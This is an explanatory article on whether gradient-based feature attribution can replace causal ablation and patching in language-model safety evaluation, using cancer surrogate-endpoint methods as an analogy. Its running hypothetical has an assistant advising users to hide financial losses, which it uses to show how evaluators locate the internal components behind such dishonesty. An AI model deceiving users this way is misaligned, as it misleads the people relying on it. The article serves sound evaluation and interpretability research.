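# Can feature attribution stand in for causal intervention in AI safety evaluation?

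## What attribution scores and interventions measure

Feature attribution methods score each part of a machine-learning model, or each part of its input, for its share in producing an output. In a causal intervention, a researcher changes one part, runs the model again and measures how the output changes. Safety evaluators use both to find the internal parts of a language model that are responsible for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. Interventions give more direct evidence, but they are slow because a large model has far too many parts to change one at a time. Evaluators therefore often rank the parts by attribution score and examine only the highest-ranked ones. How useful this ranking is depends on what the score measures, and the commonly used scores measure quite different things.

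### Activations, components and latents

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a number called a logit for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. The model computes the logits through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

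A *component* is any internal part of the model that a researcher can change separately. It may be an attention head (which carries information from one token's position to another's), a single neuron, or a connection between two such parts. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat the model as a graph with components as its nodes, and the analyst chooses how finely to divide it. A whole layer can count as one component, or every neuron at every token position can count separately.

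Neurons make awkward units, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations in a more readable form. It takes a list x of activations and works in two stages:

f = σ(Wx + b)

rebuilt x = Vf + c

The autoencoder learns the numbers in W, V, b and c, and σ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The list f is much longer than x. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild x accurately, with a penalty for activity in f, so only a few entries of f are nonzero on any given text. Each entry is called a *latent*. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the entries as weights for combining the columns of V. Each latent therefore has its own direction in the space of activations, and its value is how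 much of that direction is used to rebuild the current activations.

Researchers usually name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. These texts often share an obvious theme, and many authors then call the latent a "feature". *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) distinguishes the two terms in its glossary because latents ideally match the model's real features but may not in practice.

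### One latent, four numbers

In a hypothetical case, a company's assistant sometimes gives dishonest business advice, such as telling a user to hide a loss instead of reporting it. A sparse autoencoder on one of the model's middle layers has a latent that activates on text about fraud. An evaluator collects 1,000 prompts, samples one answer to each, and judges 100 of the answers dishonest.

She first looks at the records, where the latent's average activation is 3.0 on the prompts that drew dishonest answers and 0.5 on the rest. The difference, 2.5, is an *association score*, which is calculated from observed activity and outcomes alone. Other examples are a correlation and the latent's weight in a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the outcome from the activations. She can use such a score to see whether the latent tends to be active when the model misbehaves, but not whether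 the misbehaviour depends on the latent, since talk of fraud in the prompt might cause both.

Next she picks one prompt, on which the latent's activation is 4.0. The model is about to write either "hide" or "report", and as her metric M she takes the logit of "hide" minus the logit of "report", which is 1.0. A backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, yields the slope of M with respect to the latent: M rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation. Setting the latent to zero would change its activation by −4.0, so the slope predicts a change in M of −1.2. This is the latent's *gradient attribution*:

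gradient attribution = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the current activation, a′ is the value that the intervention would write in its place, and ∂M/∂a is the gradient, the rate at which M rises with a at the current activation. The formula multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. (If a component's activation is a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results.) The result is a first-order prediction of how the change would affect the output, computed without making the change.

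She then sets the latent to zero, lets the later layers recompute, and finds that M is now 0.2. The *realized effect* is M(a′) − M(a) = −0.8. The prediction had the right sign, but its magnitude was 50% too large.

None of this measures how often the assistant misleads people, so she holds the latent at zero, samples a new answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, and grades them all. She finds 92 dishonest answers, down from 100 before the ablation. Chance alone easily produces a gap of eight in samples of this size, so she cannot conclude that the ablation changed the behaviour.

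The four numbers are 2.5 units of activation, −1.2 logits, −0.8 logits, and perhaps eight answers in a thousand. A report could call any of them the latent's "contribution to dishonesty".

### What an intervention writes

An *ablation* removes a component's contribution, which sounds simpler than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer, the standard design of language model, has no null value for a component's output, so whoever ablates a component must write something in its place. Researchers commonly choose among three fillers. Zero ablation writes a zero. Mean ablation writes the component's average over a set of inputs, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) takes over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation writes the value that the component had on some other input. In the invented case the latent's average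 over all 1,000 prompts is 0.75, and suppose that another prompt, drawn at random, happens to give 1.5:

| Ablation | Value written | Change in activation | Gradient attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −4.0 | −1.2 |
| Mean | 0.75 | −3.25 | −0.98 |
| Resample | 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.75 |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete what varies from input to input and preserve what is constant. Zero ablation deletes both and can push the model into a state it never reaches on its own. The choice of replacement value can change a result considerably. When *Through the Looking Glass* kept only the components its method had selected and replaced all the others, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. When it replaced only the selected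 components, the choice changed the result by just seven points. Zero is easier to defend for sparse autoencoder latents than for heads or neurons, because a latent is zero whenever it does not fire. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses zero throughout as the reference value for its gradient attributions.

*Activation patching* is similar to resample ablation but more controlled. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is, so any change in the logits relates to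 which landmark is named. For the fraud latent, the evaluator might pair a question about booking "losses from the fraud" with one about booking "losses from the flood".

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying from the reference prompt into the prompt that shows the behaviour ("noising") tests whether the component was necessary for it, while copying the other way ("denoising") tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show why these tests can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, noising only one has no effect because the other still produces it, and if the output needs both, denoising only one has no effect. Real models have something like the first arrangement, in that some attention heads compensate when a researcher disables another head. In one study that Heimersheim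 and Nanda cite, they restored about 70% of the lost effect. A small realized effect therefore doesn't prove that a component plays no part.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction v, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations. The direction might be the fraud latent's own, or the difference between average activations on dishonest and honest answers. Because α can take any value, steering is well suited to measuring a *dose-response*, which is how the realized effect changes with the strength of the intervention. Steering can also push a latent well beyond any level it reaches in ordinary text.

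### Two practices under one name

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls the term "attribution" overloaded and ambiguous. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) finds it used for three separate problems: crediting an output to parts of the input, to examples in the training data, or to components of the model.

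For safety evaluation, it matters more which function the attribution explains. Suppose an evaluator trains a classifier on the recorded activations from the 1,000 prompts to predict dishonest answers from the latents. She then applies SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, to that classifier. A high score for the fraud latent means that the classifier relies on it. But the classifier is not part of the assistant, which may well compute its answers without using the latent. A colleague who takes the gradient of the assistant's own logits gets a prediction about the assistant, yet both would describe their work as feature attribution for dishonesty.

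*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that credit input features, similarly warns that most of these methods compute associational quantities relative to some reference, and that these quantities become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. From here on, "association scores" include scores that explain a separate classifier, and "gradient attribution" means only the prediction about the model itself.

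### Why evaluators want a cheaper score

An intervention requires at least one run of the model for each component on each prompt. If the autoencoder in the example has 16,000 latents, ablating each one once on each of the 1,000 prompts takes 16 million runs. Kramár and colleagues report that Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

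Gradient attribution avoids this because a single backward pass gives the slope for every component. Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components there are. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that for n prompts and k components, activation patching needs a number of passes proportional to n times k, while the gradient method needs a number proportional to n. An association score takes even less compute, because one forward pass per prompt is enough to record every latent and no gradients are needed.

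Evaluators care most about measurements of the model's sampled answers. Sampling an answer takes about one forward pass per token, so a few paragraphs take several hundred. A person or another model then has to grade the answer, which makes it impractical to repeat the measurement 16 million times.

As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues recommend computing gradient attributions for every component, then patching the components in descending order of estimated effect. Patching reveals any component whose effect the attribution overestimated. But it misses components whose effects were wrongly estimated to be near zero, because the evaluator stops before reaching them.

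### From a score to a behaviour

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder to explain which claims each kind of evidence can support. The lowest rung covers associations, the second covers the effects of interventions, and the top covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. The paper illustrates this with refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect under the conditions tested, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism.

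Joshi and colleagues also checked how well the field keeps to this. Of 185 claims from 50 papers, 53.5 percent used wording that allows a stronger causal reading than the method supports, or 47 percent if stock phrases such as "the circuit" are read charitably. This was a pilot study in which language models did most of the annotation. It assessed only wording, so it does not show that half the findings are wrong.

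Their top rung is open to some doubt for neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and one activation changed, which no doctor can do with a patient. They reply, in effect, that the claim still needs a model of what stays fixed. The two lower rungs are the ones that matter for using scores in place of experiments. Getting from an association score to a change in behaviour requires three separate inferences.

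One inference goes from association to first-order effect. Engmann, Adriano and Giese say in *From Observation to Intervention* that interpretability methods routinely treat associational evidence as if it supported conclusions about interventions, and that researchers rarely test this inference. It can fail badly, as it did in experiments that Joshi and colleagues cite. Probes can read properties such as a word's part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that probes use to read a property and measured how much worse BERT then predicted words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

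Another problem with this inference is that the evaluator's 2.5 is a *prompt-level association*, meaning that the latent and the dishonesty go together across prompts. To rank latents, she needs a *component-level association*, in which latents with higher scores have larger realized effects. The usual measure is a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Every latent on a list could have a strong prompt-level association even if their ranking by score were unrelated to the size of their effects.

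The next inference is from first-order effect to realized effect. Joshi and colleagues place gradient-based attribution on the lowest rung, along with correlations, because it involves no intervention. That describes the evidence fairly, but unlike a correlation, the gradient is the exact slope of the output under a vanishingly small intervention, computed through the model itself. A common cause that makes the latent and the dishonest answer appear together cannot produce this slope. Real interventions are larger, however, and the slope may change along the way. The prediction can therefore be wrong about *importance*, the size of the effect, or *direction*, whether the component raises or lowers the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues rank by absolute value, which ignores direction, but an evaluator needs direction to know whether removing a latent will make a model more honest.

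Even a perfectly measured realized effect is usually an effect on a logit or a loss (the model's error at predicting text), so the last step is to infer what the model does from that effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In the invented case, if "hide" and "report" are the only candidates, lowering M from 1.0 to 0.2 cuts the probability of "hide" from 73 to 55 percent. The same 0.8 drop starting from −4.0 cuts it from 1.8 to 0.8 percent. An assistant that always writes its most probable token would write "hide" both before and after the ablation in the first case, and "report" both times in the second. A full answer also depends on more than one word, since an assistant that avoids "hide" can still advise leaving the financial loss off the books a sentence later.

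## How medicine tests a substitute measure: tumour response in breast cancer

A cancer trial has to run for years before enough patients have died to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as the state of the tumour. They call the quicker measure a *surrogate* and the outcome that matters the true or final endpoint. Some surrogates have failed badly, and statisticians have worked out how to test one before anyone relies on it. Their main lesson is that a measure can predict very well which patients will live longer and still be nearly useless for judging which drugs prolong life.

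### Complete response and survival

Many patients with operable breast cancer receive drug treatment before surgery. A pathologist then examines the removed tissue, and if no invasive cancer remains in the breast or lymph nodes, the patient has had a *pathological complete response*. Doctors learn this at surgery, while relapses and deaths take years to accumulate.

Cortazar, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Pathological complete response and long-term clinical benefit in breast cancer*, tested whether the response could stand in for survival. They pooled 12 trials with 11,955 patients, 18 percent of whom had a complete response. These patients did far better than the rest. Their hazard ratio for event-free survival was 0.48, which means that at any given time they were relapsing, progressing or dying at about half the rate of the others. For death alone the ratio was 0.36. (A stricter definition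 of response gives 0.44 for event-free survival, the figure that Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, quote in their review of the subject.)

This comparison ignores which treatment each patient received. To test response as a surrogate, Cortazar and colleagues used ten randomised comparisons between treatments, with 9,440 patients. For each, they calculated how much the experimental treatment changed the odds of a complete response and the hazard of relapse or death. They then fitted a straight line to the ten pairs of effects. The line accounted for 3% of the variation in the effects on event-free survival (R² = 0.03), so a treatment's effect on response gave almost no indication of its effect on relapse or death.

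Cortazar and colleagues had only ten comparisons, and they gave several reasons why they might have missed a real relationship. The trials mixed different types of breast cancer. In most of them, the two groups' response rates differed by only 1 to 11 percentage points, which left little variation to predict from. The exception was a trial of trastuzumab, a drug against tumours that overproduce the protein HER2. The drug raised the complete response rate from 15 to 35 percent, and event-free survival at five years also differed by 13 points. But Conforti and Loibl (2025), in *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials*, analysed 15 comparisons with 12,247 patients and again found only a weak association between response and overall survival, in the whole set and in every subgroup they examined.

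Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, has a better record. Buyse and colleagues report on eight trials of drugs that target HER2, given after surgery to 21,480 patients. Across patients, disease-free and overall survival had a correlation of 0.90, and the treatment effects on the two measures also agreed closely. Disease-free survival also gives results much sooner, since a fifth of these patients have relapsed or died after about six years, while it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

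| Surrogate | Final endpoint | R² between treatment effects (95% interval) | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | Event-free survival | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | Cortazar and colleagues |
| Complete response | Overall survival | 0.24 (0.00–0.70) | Cortazar and colleagues |
| Complete response | Overall survival | 0.07 (0.00–0.48) | Conforti and Loibl |
| Disease-free survival, HER2-positive | Overall survival | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Buyse and colleagues |
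| Invasive disease-free survival | Overall survival | 0.46 (0.08–0.71) | Conforti and Loibl |

The 0.85 is slightly inflated because the analysis left out one outlying trial. Disease-free survival also counts deaths, so it partly overlaps with the outcome it is meant to predict. The 0.46 comes from trials of treatment before surgery, in a wider range of breast cancers, so the strong result for one class of treatments may not hold for another.

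### Why a good predictor can be a poor surrogate

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why the association between response and survival across patients can differ from the association across treatments. One is confounding. Patients with low-risk disease tend to respond well and live long, whatever the drug does. A complete response is therefore partly a sign that the patient would have done well anyway, and a drug that produces more responses doesn't turn high-risk patients into low-risk ones.

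A drug may also affect survival independently of tumour response, most obviously through lethal side effects. If more powerful drugs are also more toxic, the toxicity can cancel the benefit.

Buyse and colleagues suggest that arguably the most important reason is that doctors act on the surrogate. They may treat patients without a complete response more aggressively after surgery, which can prolong those patients' lives. A drug with a low response rate can then have the same survival as a drug with a high one, even if response does cause longer survival. Something similar may have happened in advanced colorectal cancer, where time to progression was once an excellent surrogate. R² was 0.98 in ten trials from a period when patients had few treatment options after progression, but 0.46 in a later set of 22 trials.

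As a compromise, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response as grounds for accelerated approval of a breast cancer drug, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Buyse and colleagues find this clinically tenable but ambiguous about whether complete response is a valid surrogate, because nobody has shown that a drug's effect on complete response correlates with its effect on long-term outcomes.

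### Prentice's criteria and what replaced them

Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition of a surrogate in 1989. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. On Prentice's definition, S is a valid surrogate if a test of whether Z affects S is also a valid test of whether Z affects T. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write his working criteria as four conditions on probability distributions:

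1. f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the true endpoint.
2. f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
3. f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
4. f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): for patients with the same surrogate value, it makes no difference to the true endpoint which treatment they received.

The fourth condition requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Critics objected that this is too strict, since few treatments affect an outcome in only one way. It is also hard to verify, because a researcher has to prove that the treatment has no further effect once the surrogate is accounted for.

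Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate the criteria with a trial of interferon in 190 patients who were losing their sight. The true endpoint was losing three lines on an eye chart within a year, and the surrogate was losing two lines within six months. Interferon turned out to be harmful, with 54 percent of treated patients losing three lines, against 38 percent on placebo. The surrogate did well on the first three criteria. The fourth can be checked in the patients who had not lost two lines at six months. By one year, 9 of 40 on interferon (22 percent) and 9 of 65 on placebo (14 percent) had lost three lines. Chance can easily produce that gap in groups so small, but a real harm that the six-month test misses can also produce it. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect.

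Other statisticians relaxed the condition by estimating the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains and requiring its lower confidence limit to exceed a threshold such as one half. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that this works only when the treatment has an enormous effect on the true endpoint, which is rare. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* raises the more basic objection that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from setting that value experimentally.

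Buyse and Molenberghs proposed two measures instead. The first is the association between the surrogate and the true endpoint among patients, after adjustment for treatment. The second, the relative effect, is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate. In the eye trial, the treatment's log odds ratio was 0.66 for the true endpoint and 0.70 for the surrogate, so the relative effect was about 0.94. However, a researcher cannot tell from one trial's ratio whether the next drug will have the same one.

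For that reason the method that Buyse, Molenberghs and others developed next uses many trials. *Individual-level association* is how closely surrogate and outcome agree among patients. *Trial-level association* is how closely the treatment effects agree among trials. If αᵢ is the effect on the surrogate in trial i, and βᵢ the effect on the true endpoint, researchers fit

βᵢ = a + b·αᵢ + errorᵢ

and report the R² of this line, as Cortazar and colleagues did for complete response. The method does not require the surrogate to cause the outcome, or to capture the whole effect. It requires only that effects on one have reliably predicted effects on the other.

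The R² required is partly a matter of convention, so statisticians also calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe it as the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let one conclude that the treatment also works on the clinical endpoint. To find it, a researcher draws a band of uncertainty around the fitted line and looks for the smallest αᵢ at which the whole band lies on the side of benefit. If the relationship is weak, the band is wide, and the threshold may be larger than any effect a real drug could achieve.

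### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate and harms the patient. Doctors took irregular heartbeats as a warning sign of cardiac death. Buyse and Molenberghs recall the "unsettling discovery" in a 1989 trial that the heart drugs encainide and flecainide reduced irregular heartbeats but greatly increased mortality. Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

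This can happen without any side effects. Suppose a trial gives 1,000 patients a new drug and 1,000 the old one, and each group has 800 type A patients and 200 type B patients. Type A patients have a 70 percent chance of survival whether or not their tumours respond. Type B patients have a 90 percent chance if their tumours respond and a 40 percent chance if they don't. The new drug raises the response rate from 20 to 50 percent in type A and lowers it from 60 to 30 percent in type B.

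| | Old drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Responders | 280 | 460 |
| Survival among responders | 79% | 73% |
| Survival among non-responders | 67% | 62% |
| Total survivors | 700 | 670 |

The new drug produces 180 more tumour responses, and responders live longer than non-responders in both groups, yet 30 more patients die. This happens because the extra responses all occur in patients whose survival doesn't depend on a response, while the patients who need a response to survive no longer have one.

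Statisticians, including VanderWeele (2013) in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, have looked for conditions that rule out the paradox. Three conditions are enough if they all hold. First, the treatment must do no harm by routes that bypass the surrogate. Second, researchers must have accounted for every common cause of the surrogate and the outcome. Third, among comparable patients, the treatment must make good surrogate values more likely, and a better value must never worsen the outcome. The invented drug fails the third condition because it lowers the response rate in type B.

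Researchers usually cannot confirm such assumptions from the data, so *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes alternatives that involve only observed quantities. Even if all the conditions hold, they guarantee only the direction of the effect, so a researcher may know that two drugs both help without knowing which helps more.

### From patients and trials to prompts and components

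An evaluator can borrow the design of these studies by treating prompts as patients and the ablation of a component as a treatment. The association across prompts between a latent's activity and dishonest answers then corresponds to the individual-level association. The association across components corresponds to the trial-level association, because each component provides one pair of numbers, its score and the actual effect of ablating it, much as each trial provided one pair for Cortazar and colleagues.

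Suppose an evaluator has recorded five components and then ablates each in turn, measuring how far the rate of dishonest answers falls:

| Component | Correlation with dishonesty across prompts | Fall after ablation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 5 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 8 |
| E | 0.4 | 2 |

Every component correlates positively with the behaviour, and most of the correlations are strong. To compare the two orderings, rank the components by score (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and by effect (5, 2, 4, 1, 3). The squared differences between the ranks add up to 30, and Spearman's formula gives

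1 − (6 × 30) / (5 × 24) = −0.5

If the effects add up, removing the two components with the highest scores lowers the rate by 5 points, while removing the two with the lowest scores lowers it by 10. Component A might simply be active whenever another component produces the dishonest answer. Five components are too few to establish that the score is systematically misleading, since shuffled orderings give −0.5 or lower more than a fifth of the time.

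The surrogate paradox has its counterpart too: a latent that is more active on dishonest answers, but whose removal makes the model more dishonest.

The analogy is imperfect in an important way, because an attribution score is a prediction that the evaluator computes before ablating anything. A complete response is an outcome that a pathologist observes after treatment, so a medical study compares two measured effects. The closest equivalent to a measured effect on the surrogate would be the ablation's effect on the component's own activity, but zero ablation always sets that activity to zero, whether or not the component is important. A score is therefore more like a forecast of a drug's benefit from laboratory tests than like a tumour response. Prentice's fourth condition has no clear meaning for such a forecast. The trial-level regression and the threshold are easier to apply, because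 they need only pairs of numbers.

In other respects the evaluator is better off than the oncologist. She can run the same prompts with and without the ablation, so the two groups do not differ by chance as groups of patients do. She can also collect hundreds of pairs, while breast cancer researchers had ten or fifteen. But she will probably test all her components on the same prompts, so an unusual batch can distort many of the measured effects at once.

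### Trial-level surrogacy for language-model evaluations

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. Developers who change such a product, for instance by rewriting its prompt, first run it on a fixed set of tasks, and another language model often grades the outputs. They may then run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version. The A/B test is slower, and Schultzberg works out when developers can skip it.

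Schultzberg's unit of analysis is the change to the product. Each change has an effect on the offline evaluation and an effect on users, and the developer needs to know whether the first has predicted the second across earlier changes of the same kind. Good agreement between the grading model and human graders is not enough to show this. Schultzberg also proves that Prentice's conditions can hold exactly within every change while the two effects are unrelated across changes, and that the reverse can happen.

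From the record of past changes he derives a rule with three outcomes: release the change, drop it, or run an A/B test. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a developer can release a change without a test when its measured gain on the evaluation is at least

μ_S + (z·√v − μ_Y) · A / C

μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the evaluation and on users, and C is the covariance between them. A is the variance of the evaluation effects plus the error variance of the new measurement, and v is the variance that remains in the user effect once the evaluation result is known. z depends on the acceptable risk of releasing a change that does not help users (1.28 for a 10 percent risk). The threshold is a version of the surrogate threshold effect, and it normally rises without limit as C approaches zero.

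Schultzberg's running example is a hypothetical customer-support assistant for which R² is 0.6. With μ_S = 0.5, μ_Y = 0.05, A = 5, C = 0.465 and √v = 0.216, the threshold is 2.94 percentage points. The rule releases 14 percent of changes and drops 6 percent, which leaves 80 percent for A/B tests. Even a surrogate with an R² of 0.9 leaves 57 percent of changes to be tested.

Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from 183 pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but R² was 0.023. The threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so the rule sent every headline to an A/B test. Schultzberg acknowledges that clarity is an odd choice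 of measure when the goal is clicks, and the result doesn't show how well language-model graders work in general. It does show that the rule can reject a score that is precise but irrelevant.

To meet the same standard for an attribution score, an evaluator would need a set of components with both scores and measured effects, comparable to the components she wants to judge by score alone. She would have to allow for noise in both. An ablation that changes eight answers in a thousand gives a very noisy estimate of a component's effect. In the support example, measurement error alone reduces an R² of 0.6 to an apparent 0.24, so a weak correlation between scores and measured effects does not by itself prove that the score is bad.

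The evaluator would also have to decide in advance which components to group together. Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes, each with an R² of exactly zero. One class has higher averages on both measures, so pooling the two produces an R² of 0.81. The same could happen if she pooled attention heads with latents. If the heads have larger attribution scores and larger effects on average, the scores will appear to predict effects very well, even though she cannot use them to tell which head or which latent matters.

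Finally, once a rule replaces testing, no new results show whether the rule still works. Developers who release changes without A/B tests no longer learn how those changes affect users, and Schultzberg recommends that they keep testing a random fraction of the changes. An evaluator who discards low-scoring components has the same problem. She can ablate a random sample of them, and repeat this when the model or the prompts change.

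## Gradient attribution checked against activation patching

*Attribution patching* uses gradients to predict the effect of an activation patch. Researchers with enough computing time can check these predictions by running the patches. Several groups have done so, and the accuracy of the predictions depends heavily on the component, the task and the model.

### Good circuits from inaccurate scores

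In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored the connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs (its blocks of neurons). They used three tasks for which earlier researchers had identified the circuit, the set of connections the model uses for the task. In the best known, *indirect object identification*, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The other two are completing a range of years and writing the documentation of a Python function.

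Syed and colleagues ranked the connections by absolute score, kept the top k for every possible k, and compared each set with the known circuit. On two of the three tasks, this method recovered the circuit better than ACDC, an automated search that patches connections one after another. On the third, ACDC did better with one choice of metric.

They then patched the connections in the small model used for the Python task and compared the effects with the scores. R² was only 0.27, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.53, so the scores overstated the effects by a factor of about two. This surprised them because they had introduced the score as an approximation to patching.

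The two results are compatible, because recovering a circuit only requires its connections to score higher than the rest. Suppose a model has 100 connections, of which 95 have no effect and a score of zero. The other five form the circuit, with effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The circuit's connections have the five highest scores, but their order is reversed, and R² between scores and effects across all 100 connections is only 0.39. An evaluator could use these scores to find which connections to examine, but would choose the least important of the five when trying to disable the most important one.

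The known circuits are also a questionable standard. People found them by hand, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore tested circuits differently. They kept the circuit's connections, replaced the values of all the others with those from a corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A circuit is *faithful* if most of the performance remains. They ran this test for six tasks on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 32,491 connections.

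On subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), the circuits found by plain attribution were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 connections. The other methods all gave a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP, which is essential for this task. A variant that uses integrated gradients, explained below, found circuits at least as faithful as those from plain attribution on all six tasks.

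The variant found better circuits even though plain attribution agreed better with patching on Kendall's rank correlation over all connections. The variant's scores did have a higher Pearson correlation with the patching effects, above 0.8 on every task. Hanna and colleagues point out that most connections hardly matter, but their order largely determines the rank correlation. Among the top 50 or so connections, the variant generally agreed better with patching. An evaluator who validates a score should therefore check the top-ranked components separately, because a correlation over thousands of irrelevant components can favour the wrong method.

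### When the gradient is nearly flat

The largest errors come from curves that level off. For example, the sigmoid metric M = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) levels off near 0 and 1. If a patch changes the activation a from 6 to −2, M falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025. Multiplying that slope by the activation change of −8 gives a predicted change of −0.020, which is more than 40 times too small.

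In the reverse patch, the activation starts at −2 and the patch sets it to 6. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the predicted change is 0.840 and the true change is 0.878. The error is 4 percent, compared with 98 percent for the original patch, even though the component and the two values are the same. An evaluator can compute both attributions with one extra backward pass and treat a large disagreement as a warning. The disagreement doesn't prove an error, because in a real model the two patches also run on different prompts, where their true effects can differ.

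Saturation can also cause overestimates. When Syed and colleagues moved one connection gradually from its original value to the corrupted one, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overstated the total change. The slope is least informative when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so its slope there is zero in every direction and plain attribution gives every component a score of zero.

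In *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues describe how this happens in attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares of its attention. With two tokens, the first one's share is exactly the sigmoid of the difference between the scores, so a difference of 6 gives it 99.8 percent of the head's attention. Judged by the gradient, changing the scores would then do almost nothing. They fix this by recomputing the head's attention shares exactly and using the gradient only for what happens afterwards. This takes little compute because it involves one head at a time, and it gives the right answer in the sigmoid example.

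*Integrated gradients* is a more general remedy. It replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the whole path:

integrated gradient = (a′ − a) · (average of ∂M/∂a between a and a′)

With enough points on the path, this equals the realized effect. Four points come close in the example, where the slopes at 5, 3, 1 and −1 give −0.890.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains why two ways of applying this to a model differ. In the first, an evaluator moves one component at a time along its path while holding the others fixed. This converges on the patching effect, but with ten points per path it needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The approximation therefore takes more compute than patching all of those heads, which needs only 1,024 forward passes.

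Hanna and colleagues use the alternative that needs less compute, which moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other. Five points along the way are enough, however many connections the model has. But everything else changes along with each connection, so a connection's score doesn't measure the effect of patching it alone. This may partly explain why their variant finds good circuits without reproducing patching's ranking of the connections.

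### When two paths cancel

A component can affect the output both directly and through later components. Suppose it raises a logit by 1.0 directly but also activates a later head that lowers the logit by 0.6, for a net effect of 0.4. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the later head's effect as −1.0, the two estimates sum to zero and gradient attribution misses the component.

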